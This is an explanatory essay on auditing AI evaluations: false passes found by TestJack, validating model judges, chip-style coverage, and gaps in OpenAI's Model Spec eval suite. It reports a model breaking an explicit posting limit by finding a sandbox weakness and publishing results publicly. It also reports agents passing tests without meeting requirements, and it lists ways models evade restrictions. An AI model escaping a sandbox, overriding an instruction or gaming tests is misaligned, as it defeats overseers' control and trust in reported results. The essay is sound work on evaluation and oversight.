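Like a testbench, a grader should record which checks ran, because ordinary tools can report success without running any. For example, if a harness runs Go's `go test` command with the name of a test that doesn't exist, the command prints a warning that there were no tests to run but still reports success, so a harness that reads only the exit code would record a pass.

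A traceable grader records each check's name, expected and actual values, and status (passed, failed or not run). The harness should treat "not run" as a missing verdict. For a model judge, the record should contain the full prompt and reply, so that an auditor can tell a real verdict from a reply that the harness failed to parse.

The record itself needs testing. When Litterick and colleagues turn off a testbench's checks, they also expect the count for each check to fall to zero. If a count stays above zero, it isn't measuring what the team thinks it is.

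Even a check that ran may provide no evidence about the agent. If a test already passes before the agent changes the software, passing it afterwards shows only that the agent didn't break the behaviour it tests. Running the tests on the original software identifies these cases.

### How TestJack looks for false passes

Even a complete record of checks can't reveal a requirement that nobody tested. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such gaps after an agent has passed a task. TestJack audits trials, meaning single attempts by one agent at one task, whereas other tools audit the tasks in a benchmark.

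The method compares three sets of behaviour. B(T₀) is the behaviour that the benchmark's tests check, B(P) is the behaviour that the prompt requires, and B(G) is the behaviour of the reference solution. Yao and colleagues assume that each set lies inside the next:

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

In the sales task, the prompt requires a total for every month, but the tests might check the totals only for months with sales. The reference solution does what the prompt requires and also prints the months in calendar order, which nobody requested. A false pass is a trial that fails in the gap between B(T₀) and B(P), where the prompt requires something that the tests don't check, such as the total for a month without sales.

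To prove that a trial is a false pass, TestJack needs a witness test, which must meet three conditions:

- it checks something that the prompt requires
- the reference solution passes it
- the trial fails it

The first condition excludes a test for calendar order, which would penalise a trial only for differing from the reference solution. The second guards against tests in which a language model has written the wrong expected total.

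Two AI agents carry out the audit. The audit agent, which uses GPT-5.5, does most of the work:

1. It builds three copies of the software, one with the trial's changes, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Tests that pass on the third copy are no evidence that the trial works.
2. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and notes whether the benchmark's tests cover each one and whether the trial implements it.
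3. It searches the trial's code for branches that the tests never run, for signs that the code fits the tests and not the task, and for other defects. Mutation testing, which plants small faults to see whether the tests catch them, helps it decide where to look.
4. For each suspected defect, it writes a test and runs it on the trial and the reference solution. It has up to three rounds to find a test that separates them.
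5. It writes a report that explains each defect and why the benchmark's tests missed it.

A reviewer agent then rejects any new test that requires more than the prompt does. Its instructions forbid inferring requirements from the reference solution. TestJack refutes the trial if the trial fails any test the reviewer accepts.

One example is a SWE-bench Pro task to make Navidrome, a music server, store the location of every album's artwork. This requires a new database column and a full rescan of the music files. The benchmark grades solutions with a single test, whose changed line checks only that the scanner finds a file called `cover.jpg`.

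GPT-5.6 Sol passed without creating the column. TestJack's witness test uses Navidrome's own code to set up a temporary database, then checks for the column. It finds the column with the reference solution but not with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Navidrome's existing tests also fail on GPT-5.6 Sol's solution, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing trials by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. TestJack refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. This lowered the resolution rate, the share of all 8,862 trials that count as successes, from 50.6% to 33.2%.

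| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

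DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with purpose-written tests, accounted for 80% of the refutations. Without it, the share refuted is 18.6% (305 of 1,639), so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks.

The high rate on DeepSWE may be due partly to the length of its tasks rather than to carelessly written tests. Longer tasks have more requirements, and one missed requirement is enough to refute a trial. If an agent meets each of 30 independent requirements 98% of the time, it meets all of them in about 55% of its attempts.

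SWE-bench Verified has the lowest rate. Its tasks are smaller, and TestJack can't refute a reference solution that a model reproduces from memory, because the copy will pass any test that the original passes.

The corrected rates also don't estimate how many tasks the agents actually completed. TestJack examined only trials that had passed, so it could correct false passes but not false fails. Some of the other 4,375 trials may have been correct, especially on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI's reviewers found many tests that reject valid work.

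### How often TestJack is wrong

Yao and colleagues don't report what share of the refutations human engineers would confirm. Running the reference solution against the tests can't measure that share, because TestJack discards any test that the reference solution fails. The reference solution therefore passes every remaining test, no matter how unfair those tests are.

The paper compares the full audit with a cheaper version of TestJack on three of the benchmarks. The cheaper version writes some tests from the task alone, audits up to three randomly chosen trials per task, and runs every witness test on all the task's other passing trials. It cost $4,037, 84.6% less than the full audit, and refuted 72.4% of the trials that the full audit had refuted. It also refuted many trials that the full audit had not. The counts below follow from the published totals and percentages.

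| | Cheaper version refutes | Cheaper version accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit refutes | 916 | 349 | 1,265 |
| Full audit accepts | 947 | 719 | 1,666 |
| Total | 1,863 | 1,068 | 2,931 |

The two versions agree on 55.8% of the trials, which is weak agreement because two unrelated methods with the same refutation rates would agree on about 48% by chance. The cheaper version refuted 72.4% of the trials that the full audit refuted, but it also refuted 63.6% of all the trials, so a random selection of that size would have included about 63.6% of the full audit's refutations.

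The full audit also made 916 of the cheaper version's 1,863 refutations (49.2%), and the paper calls this share the cheaper version's precision. Precision usually means the share of findings that are correct, but here it measures only agreement between two versions of the same tool.

The 947 trials that only the cheaper version refuted are the most informative. If most of them are defective, the full audit misses many false passes and 34.4% is too low. If most are sound, TestJack's agents accept unfair tests, and some of the full audit's 1,545 refutations are probably wrong too. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear prompts, which at least partly supports the second explanation.

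They also ran SWE-ABS, a tool that strengthens a benchmark's tests without looking at any trials. It refuted only 248 trials, 125 of which the full audit had also refuted. Looking at real trials leads to more refutations, but without human checks it isn't clear how many of the extra refutations are correct.

An outsider could settle much of this by checking a random sample of refutations, because each comes with a test that anyone can rerun. Two engineers could read the prompt and the witness test for 100 refuted trials and decide independently whether the test is fair. If a fifth of all the refutations proved wrong, the corrected resolution rate would be 36.7% instead of 33.2%. Running the audit on correct solutions by independent programmers would also help, since any refutation of those would be a clear error.

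### When the reference solution or the prompt is wrong

TestJack depends on the reference solution to confirm its tests. If the reference solution lacks something the prompt requires, it fails a valid witness test, so TestJack throws the test away and misses false passes. The errors in BIRD's reference queries show that this is a realistic concern.

A reference solution can also be correct but reflect only one reading of the prompt. One DeepSWE task concerns a text window that can scroll automatically as new lines arrive. The prompt calls for a flag named `is_following_end` without defining it. The flag could mean only that the user is looking at the last line, or also that automatic scrolling is on. The reference solution uses the second meaning, while all 30 passing trials that TestJack audited use the first. Each of these trials fails a test that the reference solution passes, although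 none is clearly wrong.

In such cases, TestJack treats a requirement as explicit if the audit agent can quote where the prompt states it, and any trial that breaks an explicit requirement is refutable. Otherwise the requirement is implicit, and TestJack counts how many models usually ignore it. If more than half do, TestJack attributes the failures to the prompt and doesn't refute the trials. It applied this rule to the scrolling task. The cheaper version found unclear prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

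A majority of models isn't a reliable guide to what a prompt means. The rule counts a reasonable reading as wrong if only 40% of models choose it over the reference solution's, and it excuses models for skipping a requirement any programmer would recognise if 60% of them do so. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and note that agents may skip such work because tests seldom reward it. They audited only one model on the two SWE-bench benchmarks, so there was no majority in those cases.

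Explicit requirements can be disputed too. In a SWE-bench Pro task from Open Library, an online catalogue, a program must move readers' notes between books and count the notes it can't move. In one trial, the model's program always reports a single failure, which is correct for the benchmark's only test case but wrong whenever there are more conflicts. It also abandons the whole move when one note conflicts. Yao and colleagues consider this a false pass, but note that the prompt mentions "one failure" and could be read as permitting a complete rollback. They do not claim that the model cheated deliberately.

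OpenAI's audits showed that some tasks also violate the assumption that the benchmark's tests check only what the prompt requires. Yao and colleagues leave such tasks to the benchmark's owner, because auditing a passing trial can't repair an unfair test.

### What a model judge should prove

TestJack's reviewer is a model judge that evaluates tests rather than answers. Judges that grade answers directly have fewer safeguards because no program runs to confirm their verdicts.

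One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard University and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked this correct. The judge also accepted empty replies to questions whose stored answer was "N/A".

Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this judge was validated. Their main findings criticise WebArena for using it without checking its accuracy, but their detailed assessment credits the benchmark with a quantitative evaluation. An auditor therefore needs to read the validation itself and check which answers it included, because a judge could do well on ordinary answers and still accept empty ones.

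To check a judge's agreement with people, at least two people should grade a sample of real answers without seeing its verdicts. Suppose they find 160 of 200 answers right and 40 wrong, and the judge passes 156 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. The judge agrees with them 91% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would agree 80% of the time. It fails 2.5% of the right answers and passes 35% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an agent that is right 20% of the time would score 47.5%.

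The auditor should ask for the rates of false passes and false fails separately. The sample also needs enough wrong answers, because with only 40, the true rate of false passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. People will also disagree about some answers, and their rate of disagreement shows how much accuracy to expect from the judge.

The auditor can check the judge's self-consistency by running it five times on each answer and counting the answers that receive mixed verdicts. Taking the majority verdict reduces this variation, but it won't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time, such as always accepting 53 minutes when the correct answer is 63.

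**Adversarial answers.** The sample should include wrong answers that might fool the judge, such as empty replies, lists of every possible answer, confident explanations of a wrong result, and text containing instructions to the judge. TestJack's reviewer is told to ignore any instructions in the code or tests. This is a sensible precaution, but an auditor needs to know how often such attempts succeed.

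The validation should also report results separately for each model that wrote the answers, in case the judge favours its own family. TestJack used GPT-5.5 to audit trials by GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so a human check of its refutations should include all three. Zhu and colleagues note that language models' accuracy as annotators varies between subjects, so a judge's good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. The harness should keep the judge's version and prompt fixed, and its developers should repeat the validation when either changes.

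## How chip verification defines and measures coverage

Even a perfect grader can't detect a fault in a situation that the tests never create. Chip engineers therefore measure which situations their tests have reached, and call the result coverage. They depend on it most when a generator draws the inputs at random, because the generator's rules don't show which of the possible inputs it has produced.

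*Coverage Cookbook*, a guide for verification engineers by Allan, Chidolue and colleagues, describes two kinds of coverage. Functional coverage is used to check whether the tests verified every feature in the plan, and code coverage is used to check whether they left any of the design's code unexercised.

### Code, functional and assertion coverage

A simulator measures code coverage automatically while it runs the design. Functional coverage takes more work because engineers must first list the situations to test, usually from the specification. Assertion coverage counts how often each rule built into a testbench or design applied during simulation. For example, the rule "every request receives a reply within four clock cycles" applies only once a request arrives.

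The definitions below mostly follow OpenTitan's verification guide.

| Measure | What it counts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Lines of the design's code that ran | Is there code that no test reached? |
| Branch coverage | Outcomes of each decision, such as the two sides of an `if` | Did the tests take every path out of each decision? |
| Toggle coverage | Bits that changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 | Did any signal keep one value throughout the tests? |
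| State-machine coverage | States the design entered, and moves between them | Did the design enter every state and make every move? |
| Functional coverage | Situations on the written list that occurred | Did the tests create what the team planned to test? |
| Assertion coverage | Times that an assertion's starting condition occurred | Did each rule ever apply? |

OpenTitan uses an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, to show why engineers need both code and functional coverage. The input pairs 00 and 11 run all the code and set every signal to both 0 and 1, so code coverage reaches 100%. But an OR gate gives the same outputs for those two pairs, so the tests would pass with either gate. A functional coverage list with all four input pairs would show that 01 and 10 were not tested.

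Functional coverage can miss parts of a design that its list leaves out. If a design contains two AND gates and the list covers only one, functional coverage can reach 100% while the other gate stays idle. Code coverage would show that the second gate was never exercised.

OpenTitan's guide also claims that functional coverage shows whether a design works correctly. This holds for the gate if the list pairs each input with its correct output, because the wrong gate would leave some entries empty. Nobody can list every correct output of a large design, so separate checks have to verify the results. Litterick, who also presented the UVM audit tutorial, warns in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Coverage* (2015) that teams often forget this "in the drive for coverage completion".

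### Bins, crosses and the score

Engineers write UVM testbenches in a language called SystemVerilog. An early Accellera draft of its coverage rules defines a bin as a name and a counter attached to a set or sequence of values. At a chosen moment, called the sampling event, the testbench reads the value and adds one to the matching bin's counter. A guard condition can stop the counting, for example during a reset. A cross combines every bin of one item with every bin of another. Bin counts are easy to get wrong, and the draft itself gives 64 combinations for two four-bit variables when the correct number is 16 × 16 = 256.

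Suppose a router handles 4 packet types, 4 lengths and 4 destinations. The plan has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 single-value bins and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 crossed bins. Four well-chosen packets can hit all 12 single-value bins but only 4 of the 64 crossed bins. The crossed bins matter if, for instance, the router damages only the longest packets of one type sent to one destination.

The basic formula is:

functional coverage = bins hit / bins planned

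A bin counts as hit when its counter reaches a set minimum, which ASIC World's SystemVerilog reference gives as 1 by default. Tools can also combine the scores of several groups of bins into a weighted average, as Tala describes for Vera, another testbench language. If group *i* has score *cᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, then:

total coverage = Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The weights can greatly change the total. Suppose the tests have hit all 12 single-value bins and 40 of the 64 crossed bins. Counting every bin equally gives 52/76, or 68%. If the tool instead gives equal weight to type, length, destination and the cross, it averages three scores of 100% and one of 62.5%, and reports 91%. Sprott, Marriott and Graham, in *Navigating The Functional Coverage Black Hole* (2015), recommend setting weights by the project's technical and business priorities, and checking which parts of the chip have the most new code.

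### How many random packets it takes

If each random packet is equally likely to hit any of the 64 crossed bins, the first packet always hits a new one. Later packets increasingly repeat old combinations. When *k* bins are still empty, the chance that the next packet hits one of them is *k*/64, so the average wait is 64/*k* packets. Adding up the waits gives the expected total:

64 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64) ≈ 304 packets

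The first 64 packets hit about 41 bins on average. Hitting the last four bins takes 133 packets, so 44% of the packets go towards the last 6% of the bins. Hitting all the single-value bins takes only about 12 random packets on average.

Rare combinations take far longer to hit. Suppose the generator picks one packet type 1% of the time and the longest length 1% of the time, while the four destinations stay equally likely. Each bin that combines that type and length then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 1 in 40,000. Hitting all four bins takes about 83,000 packets on average.

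A rule can also make a bin impossible to hit. If the generator gives one packet type only the shortest length, 12 crossed bins stay empty and coverage cannot exceed 52/64, or 81%. The team then must find out whether the specification forbids those packets or the rule is too strict.

Some bins depend on conditions inside the chip that engineers can influence only through its inputs. In an example from Foretellix, tests must cover each of five states once with a buffer full and once with it not full, which makes ten bins. Sending packets in quickly and slowing their exit may fill the buffer, but the same traffic may make some of the states unlikely.

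In *LLM4DV*, Zhang, Szekely and colleagues (2023) sent 100,000 random valid inputs to each of several designs. These inputs hit every bin for three of the designs and none for a fourth, which detects regular steps in a series of numbers. Random numbers almost never form a regular series, so sending more would probably not have helped much.

### Coverage closure

Engineers work towards full coverage in a loop, and they call its completion coverage closure:

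1. The team writes a plan that lists the situations to test and the checks that go with them.
2. Engineers write the bins and the code that samples them.
3. They run the tests with many seeds and merge the results.
4. They study each empty bin to find out why no test hit it.
5. They change the generator's rules, write a directed test (one with inputs chosen by hand) or exclude the bin with a stated reason. Then they run the tests again.

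The simplest way to cover the router's four rare bins is to make all types and lengths equally likely in some of the runs. A directed test could also send the four missing packets, but it would try only one example of each.

Coverage usually rises quickly and then levels off until someone writes new scenarios. Foretellix notes that it can also fall for a good reason, because a newly found bug may show the team that it needs more bins, which start empty. OpenTitan's guide says that functional tests easily reach 90% code coverage, and that much of the rest may be code that no input can reach. OpenTitan uses a formal verification tool to find such code automatically, and a designer and a verification engineer then review the result.

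Part of the loop can also be automated. In *Fuzzing Hardware Like Software*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues point out that an ordinary constrained-random generator doesn't use coverage to choose its inputs. They translated chip designs into software and tested them with a fuzzer, which keeps inputs that reach new code and makes small changes to them. In their experiments, the fuzzer reached similar state-machine coverage in about a hundredth of the time constrained-random testing took. Zhang and colleagues gave language models a list of missed bins after each round. On the design where random inputs hit no bins, one model's inputs hit 98.8% of them.

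The value of coverage depends on the quality of the plan, so it matters who reviews the plan. At OpenTitan, the verification team discusses its plan face to face with the block's designers, other verification engineers, project leads, the engineers of the larger chip, the software team and the product architect. The review can also expose vague language in the specification. UT Austin's *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018) recommend organizing such a plan into verification requirements, each of which groups the stimulus, checks and coverage points for one design requirement.

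### What sign-off at 100% means

Before a team approves a design for manufacture, it compares coverage with set targets. OpenTitan aims for 100% on every applicable measure after exclusions. Chattar (2020), in slides on sign-off at the chip designer Arm, gives a target of 95% for line and branch coverage, with an explanation for any code left uncovered. The most important functional coverage must be complete, and a second tier must reach the high 90s.

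A functional score of 100% means that the tests hit every bin that the team planned and didn't exclude. If the router team excludes the 12 impossible bins and hits the other 52, the reported score is 100%, not 81%. OpenTitan requires a written reason and designer approval for each exclusion. It accepts exclusions for items that are very hard to reach and that the team considers low risk, so a design can have 100% coverage and still contain a feature that nobody tested. Exclusions can become outdated when the design changes, and OpenTitan requires a new review when that happens.

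The score also doesn't mean that the design is free of bugs, even within the bins. Each bin covers many inputs, and a single hit tests only one of them, so it can easily miss a fault that only a few of them trigger. Foretellix therefore recommends hitting each bin many times in different ways. Rerunning one test with the same seed would raise the counter without testing anything new.

### Auditing the coverage model

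Litterick argues that teams should question full bins as well as empty ones, which most teams don't do. A mistake in stimulus or checks will probably make tests fail, but a mistake in the coverage code seldom has visible consequences and may just raise the score. He relies on his experience with many clients and doesn't count how often each mistake occurs, and his employer sells verification services. But his examples come from real projects, and an auditor can look for each of them.

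A requirement missing from the coverage plan doesn't appear as an empty bin; Sprott and colleagues call it "simply invisible". To look for such gaps, a reviewer can divide each feature in the specification into independent parts and check that together they cover the whole feature. Litterick suggests a table that states what to cover, when to sample it and under what conditions. Inexperienced teams often leave out the sampling times and conditions, so they plan for the contents of packets but not for their timing. For the router, a list of types, lengths and destinations would miss two packets arriving at once for the same port, or a reset while a packet is halfway through.

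The auditor checks that the code matches the plan by comparing each entry in the plan with its bins, especially at extreme values. In one graphics project, the tests never drew an arc with a length or radius of zero. After a review with the software team, the engineers added bins for zero. To fill them, they had to widen the stimulus, and they found several important bugs. Automatic bins can also hide an untested extreme value. ASIC World gives a default limit of 64 automatic bins per item. If 64 bins divide the values of a 32-bit number equally, zero shares a bin with about 67 million other values.

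Coverage code can overcount if it samples at the wrong moment. A testbench can write ten values to a configuration register before the chip reads it, so the chip uses only the last value. If the bins count every write, they record ten tested settings instead of one. Litterick recommends counting a setting when the chip acts on it. Similarly, bins for resets in different states should ignore the reset that starts the simulation, since the chip wasn't yet in any state.

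The order of events may also matter. Sprott and colleagues describe an audio chip that interrupts music for a phone call. Separate bins might show that the tests muted one channel and gradually changed the volume of another, but neither bin records the order in which these happened. The sound could still be wrong when they happen in a particular order.

**Does a single test produce the right counts?** The auditor runs one test alone, works out from its log what happened, and compares every bin with the expected number. Tumbush and Spear (2011) show a typical simulator report, which gives a count for each bin as well as the percentage. Litterick's example is a packet switch that receives ten packets, one with a deliberate error. If the switch should discard the damaged packet, and the crossed bins are meant to count deliveries, the numbers should be:

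| Item | Expected count |
|---|---|
| Packets received | 10 |
| Packets with an error | 1 |
| Packets discarded | 1 |
| Packets delivered | 9 |
| Delivered packets that the scoreboard checked | 9 |
| Total of all crossed bins | 9 |

A total of 10 in the last row would mean the testbench had counted a delivery that never took place. A total of 18 would suggest that it sampled every packet twice. Neither error would necessarily change the coverage percentage, because a bin with two hits adds no more to it than a bin with one, so the auditor has to compare the counts.

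Litterick also automated some of these comparisons for a testbench with 60 assertions and 30 coverage points. One rule was that if an assertion had checked *N* transactions, no related bin could have counted more than *N*. The team identified about 40 such rules and implemented some. The rules exposed wrongly coded assertions and misleading coverage of transaction contents. They can't find a missing requirement because they only compare counters that already exist.

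### Coverage without checks

A bin can fill up while no check is active. The router may deliver a packet of every type, length and destination with scrambled contents, and functional coverage will still be 100% if nothing compares the contents. Sprott and colleagues therefore want a check for every coverage item, and they treat it as a warning sign if the person who wrote the coverage has never looked at the checks. Coverage without checks is more likely when code is reused, because a team may import a supplier's bins without the checks that made them meaningful.

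Even an active check may need more than one bin. If an assertion requires event A to cause B or C, its counter shows that the rule held but not which outcome occurred, so C may never have occurred. Litterick recommends a separate coverage point for each outcome.

An opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering makes a broader criticism. It traces crossed coverage to early work on switches and routers, where engineers wanted to see traffic go from every input to every output. A packet that reached an output was evidence that the route worked. The article argues that engineers lost this evidence when they applied the same method to other kinds of chip. It says coverage points now have no connection to the checks or the stimulus, and it calls such metrics "unethical".

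That description is too sweeping for a team that follows the advice of Litterick or Sprott and colleagues, but the article gives some evidence that the problem is common. Its author worked with a start-up whose tool put faults into designs and ran the existing tests. Many users were surprised by how many checks were missing or switched off. The article gives no figures, and the start-up had a product to sell. Still, the tool checked whether any test fails when the design is wrong, which a coverage score can't show.

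Teams can also raise the score by choosing easy bins. According to Sprott and colleagues, teams often implement low-priority items before important ones, especially when the low-priority items are easy. Litterick notes that a competent engineer could reach 100% late in a project by deleting difficult bins, widening ranges or sampling more often. He thinks deliberate manipulation is rare, but ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. An auditor can look for both by comparing the current bins with those the team approved at the plan review, and asking why each bin removed, merged or widened since then was changed.

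## What coverage means for an AI evaluation

Developers and researchers use "coverage" for at least five different measures of AI evaluations, so a coverage percentage means little unless the reader knows what total it is based on and who chose that total. A chip team that reports 95% coverage can produce the list of lines of code or planned bins behind the figure, but AI evaluations have no standard list.

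| What the tests cover | Denominator | Who chooses it | What 100% can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Lines or branches in the harness | Its programmers, by writing the code | Safeguards that nobody wrote |
| Solution code | Lines or branches in the agent's program | The agent, by writing the program | Features that the agent left out |
| Written requirements | Clauses in a task prompt or a specification of behaviour | The people who wrote the document and divided it into clauses | Anything the document omits |
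| Combinations of situations | Bins formed from chosen dimensions and their values | The evaluator | Dimensions that nobody considered |
| Capabilities or risks | Entries in a taxonomy, a company policy or a law | Researchers, developers or legislators | Entries with only a few weak tests |

### Coverage of code

Ordinary coverage tools can measure how much of a harness's code runs during an evaluation. After an error-free run of the constructed harness with four planted faults, such a tool would mark the three faulty exception handlers as unexecuted. It wouldn't flag the fourth fault, the shared sandbox, because the line that creates the sandbox runs every time.

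Coverage of solution code is harder to interpret because each agent's solution has a different number of lines. Suppose a reference solution has 200 lines and the benchmark's tests run 180 of them, or 90%. An agent that leaves out a feature might write only 150 lines, and the same tests might run all 150, so the incomplete program would have higher coverage, at 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to the Navidrome task had this kind of gap. The model never wrote the code for the missing database column, so a coverage tool had no lines there to mark as unexecuted. An auditor should therefore also measure the tests' coverage of the reference solution, which has the same number of lines whichever agent is being tested.

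Researchers also tried to apply code coverage to neural networks themselves. Line coverage is uninformative there because almost any input runs all of a network's code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. But in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a more skewed mix of outputs. An activated neuron doesn't correspond to any situation that a tester wanted to try, so higher neuron coverage doesn't indicate a better test.

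### The Model Spec count

When a developer publishes a specification for its model, outsiders can count the requirements in it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its central rule is a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules outrank an application developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, has no authority unless someone in the chain delegates it.

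OpenAI also publishes tests for this document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a suite of 596 prompts for 225 focus areas, each an important clause. A language model uses a short rubric to grade every response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model broke an explicit instruction while attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the competition's instructions say to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in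 its sandbox and then posted its results publicly.

Yoav Hollander, who founded Foretellix and helped originate coverage-driven verification for chips, counted the public suite's prompts for each clause. In a Foretellix (2026) post, he reports 47 prompts for the general chain-of-command clause and none for the clause he considers decisive, which begins "In some cases, users may implicitly delegate authority to tool outputs". He also reports none for the four clauses on controlling and communicating side effects or the two on confirming before an irreversible action.

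The delegation clause covers cases where a user wants the model to follow instructions it finds while working. For example, if a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, the assistant should follow the relevant parts of the project's README file. Under the Model Spec, the model should follow such instructions when they are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask first when they could have serious side effects. In the speedrun, OpenAI's request to attempt the task delegated some authority to the competition's rules, but the explicit limit on posting outranked them. Hollander argues that the suite tests the general clause only in its easy form, where nobody has delegated anything, even though that clause arguably already settles this case.

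OpenAI's pages give totals but no count for each clause, so they can't be used to check Hollander's count of 47 prompts for one clause and zero for others. The count is still easy to check, because Hollander published a script for repeating it and the code for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* lets users select prompts by focus area. The totals do show that the suite has few prompts per focus area. The average is 2.6, and if one clause has 47, the other 224 average about 2.5.

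Guo and Wolfe write that the dataset covers all policy sections, yet the entire section on side effects has no prompts. They partly resolve this in their list of limitations, where they restrict the claim to text-only interactions and add that OpenAI measures agentic behaviour with internal evaluations. A companion article, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that OpenAI tried to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a few examples.

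The restriction to text doesn't fully explain the gap, because the suite's prompts may include messages from tools. Someone could write a short test, with no need for a sandbox, in which a user limits where the model may post and a file the model opens contains a request to post somewhere else.

Coverage also depends on the denominator. The 225 focus areas are the clauses that the prompts deal with, so coverage of that list is 100% by construction. Adding Hollander's seven untested clauses lowers it only to 225/232, or 97%, even though those seven include every clause that he found most relevant to the incident. The same problem affects the compliance scores. If each prompt counts equally, the general clause determines 7.9% of a model's score and the delegation clause determines none of it. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they haven't weighted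 the prompts by importance or by how often each situation arises in use.

Hollander counted only the public suite, and he acknowledges in Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* that he could be wrong about what OpenAI tested. The company may have many private tests of the delegation clause. But OpenAI says the evaluations it had before deployment did not capture the failures it later saw. Outsiders can't tell whether those evaluations left out the situations where the model later failed, or included them and the model passed. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan argues that developers should describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how closely the models do so. Publishing the number of private tests for each clause would be a modest start, and it wouldn't reveal the tests themselves.

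More prompts for the clause might not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. If the model had lost track of the Slack limit after hours of work, it could still have passed a short test of the same conflict. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission only because they couldn't escape the sandbox. A grader that looked only for a public post would have passed them, so a test of this clause should record attempts as well as results.

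An alternative is to generate tests for each statement in the document. *SpecEval* (2025) automates this for the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models. Statements without a test are then easy to spot. However, the method relies on language models as judges, and a judge may misread an ambiguous clause that the model it is grading also misread.

### Coverage of risks and legal duties

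Tests can also cover a list of risks that someone else has drawn up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% evaluate only known risks that their developers defined in advance, such as toxic language. Other risks include emergent behaviour and unforeseen failures. The 81% is a share of benchmarks, and one broad benchmark could cover more risks than ten narrow ones, so the figure doesn't show how much of any risk list the 210 benchmarks cover together.

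*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates benchmark coverage of ten risk categories. Coverage is high for risks involving several agents, memory, and private data, and moderate to high for autonomy and control. It is low for risks from an agent's environment and the wider ecosystem of tools and services. These ratings don't measure the quality of the tests in a category. The study also finds that agent-safety benchmarks can lead to contradictory conclusions because they differ in which risks they measure and how. Where a category has several benchmarks, an auditor should compare how they rank the same models.

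Laws provide another list. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The accompanying Code of Practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks into these four categories and ran them on 18 models.

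An even split would give each risk 297 items, but those items could still cover a narrow range of situations. The project therefore also varies the form of the test. It presents items as their developers wrote them, with changes that preserve their intent, and in richer scenarios where the model acts as an agent. Crossing the three forms with the four risks gives 12 bins. If the bin for loss of control in agent scenarios were empty, for instance, the evidence on that risk would come only from written questions.

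*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) maps benchmarks against the Act's requirements and divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the context of its use). It argues that existing benchmarks concentrate on performance and basic capabilities, and that their designers did not intend them to measure legal compliance. No benchmark can test some duties, such as a provider's duty to report serious incidents, because questions put to a model can't establish what the company does. Before calculating a coverage percentage, an auditor should separate the duties that model tests can inform from those that require company records or interviews.

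### How a coverage map works

A list of risks or clauses treats each entry separately, but the speedrun failure came from a combination of conditions. The conflicting instruction came from legitimate task material, the action was hard to undo, and the run was long. Hollander proposes recording such combinations in a coverage map, a set of dimensions that each have a few values. He calls the map's bins "buckets".

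His map for this kind of failure has four input dimensions, which the evaluator can set:

- the source of the instruction, which may be the person in charge, the task's own material or unrelated text
- the type of conflict
- whether the action is reversible
- whether the conflict arises early, midway or late in the run

It also has output dimensions, which the evaluator can only observe. One is how the model gets around a restriction. It may exploit a weakness, split a forbidden action into innocent-looking steps, or use a permitted route for an unintended purpose. Another is whether the model describes what it is doing.

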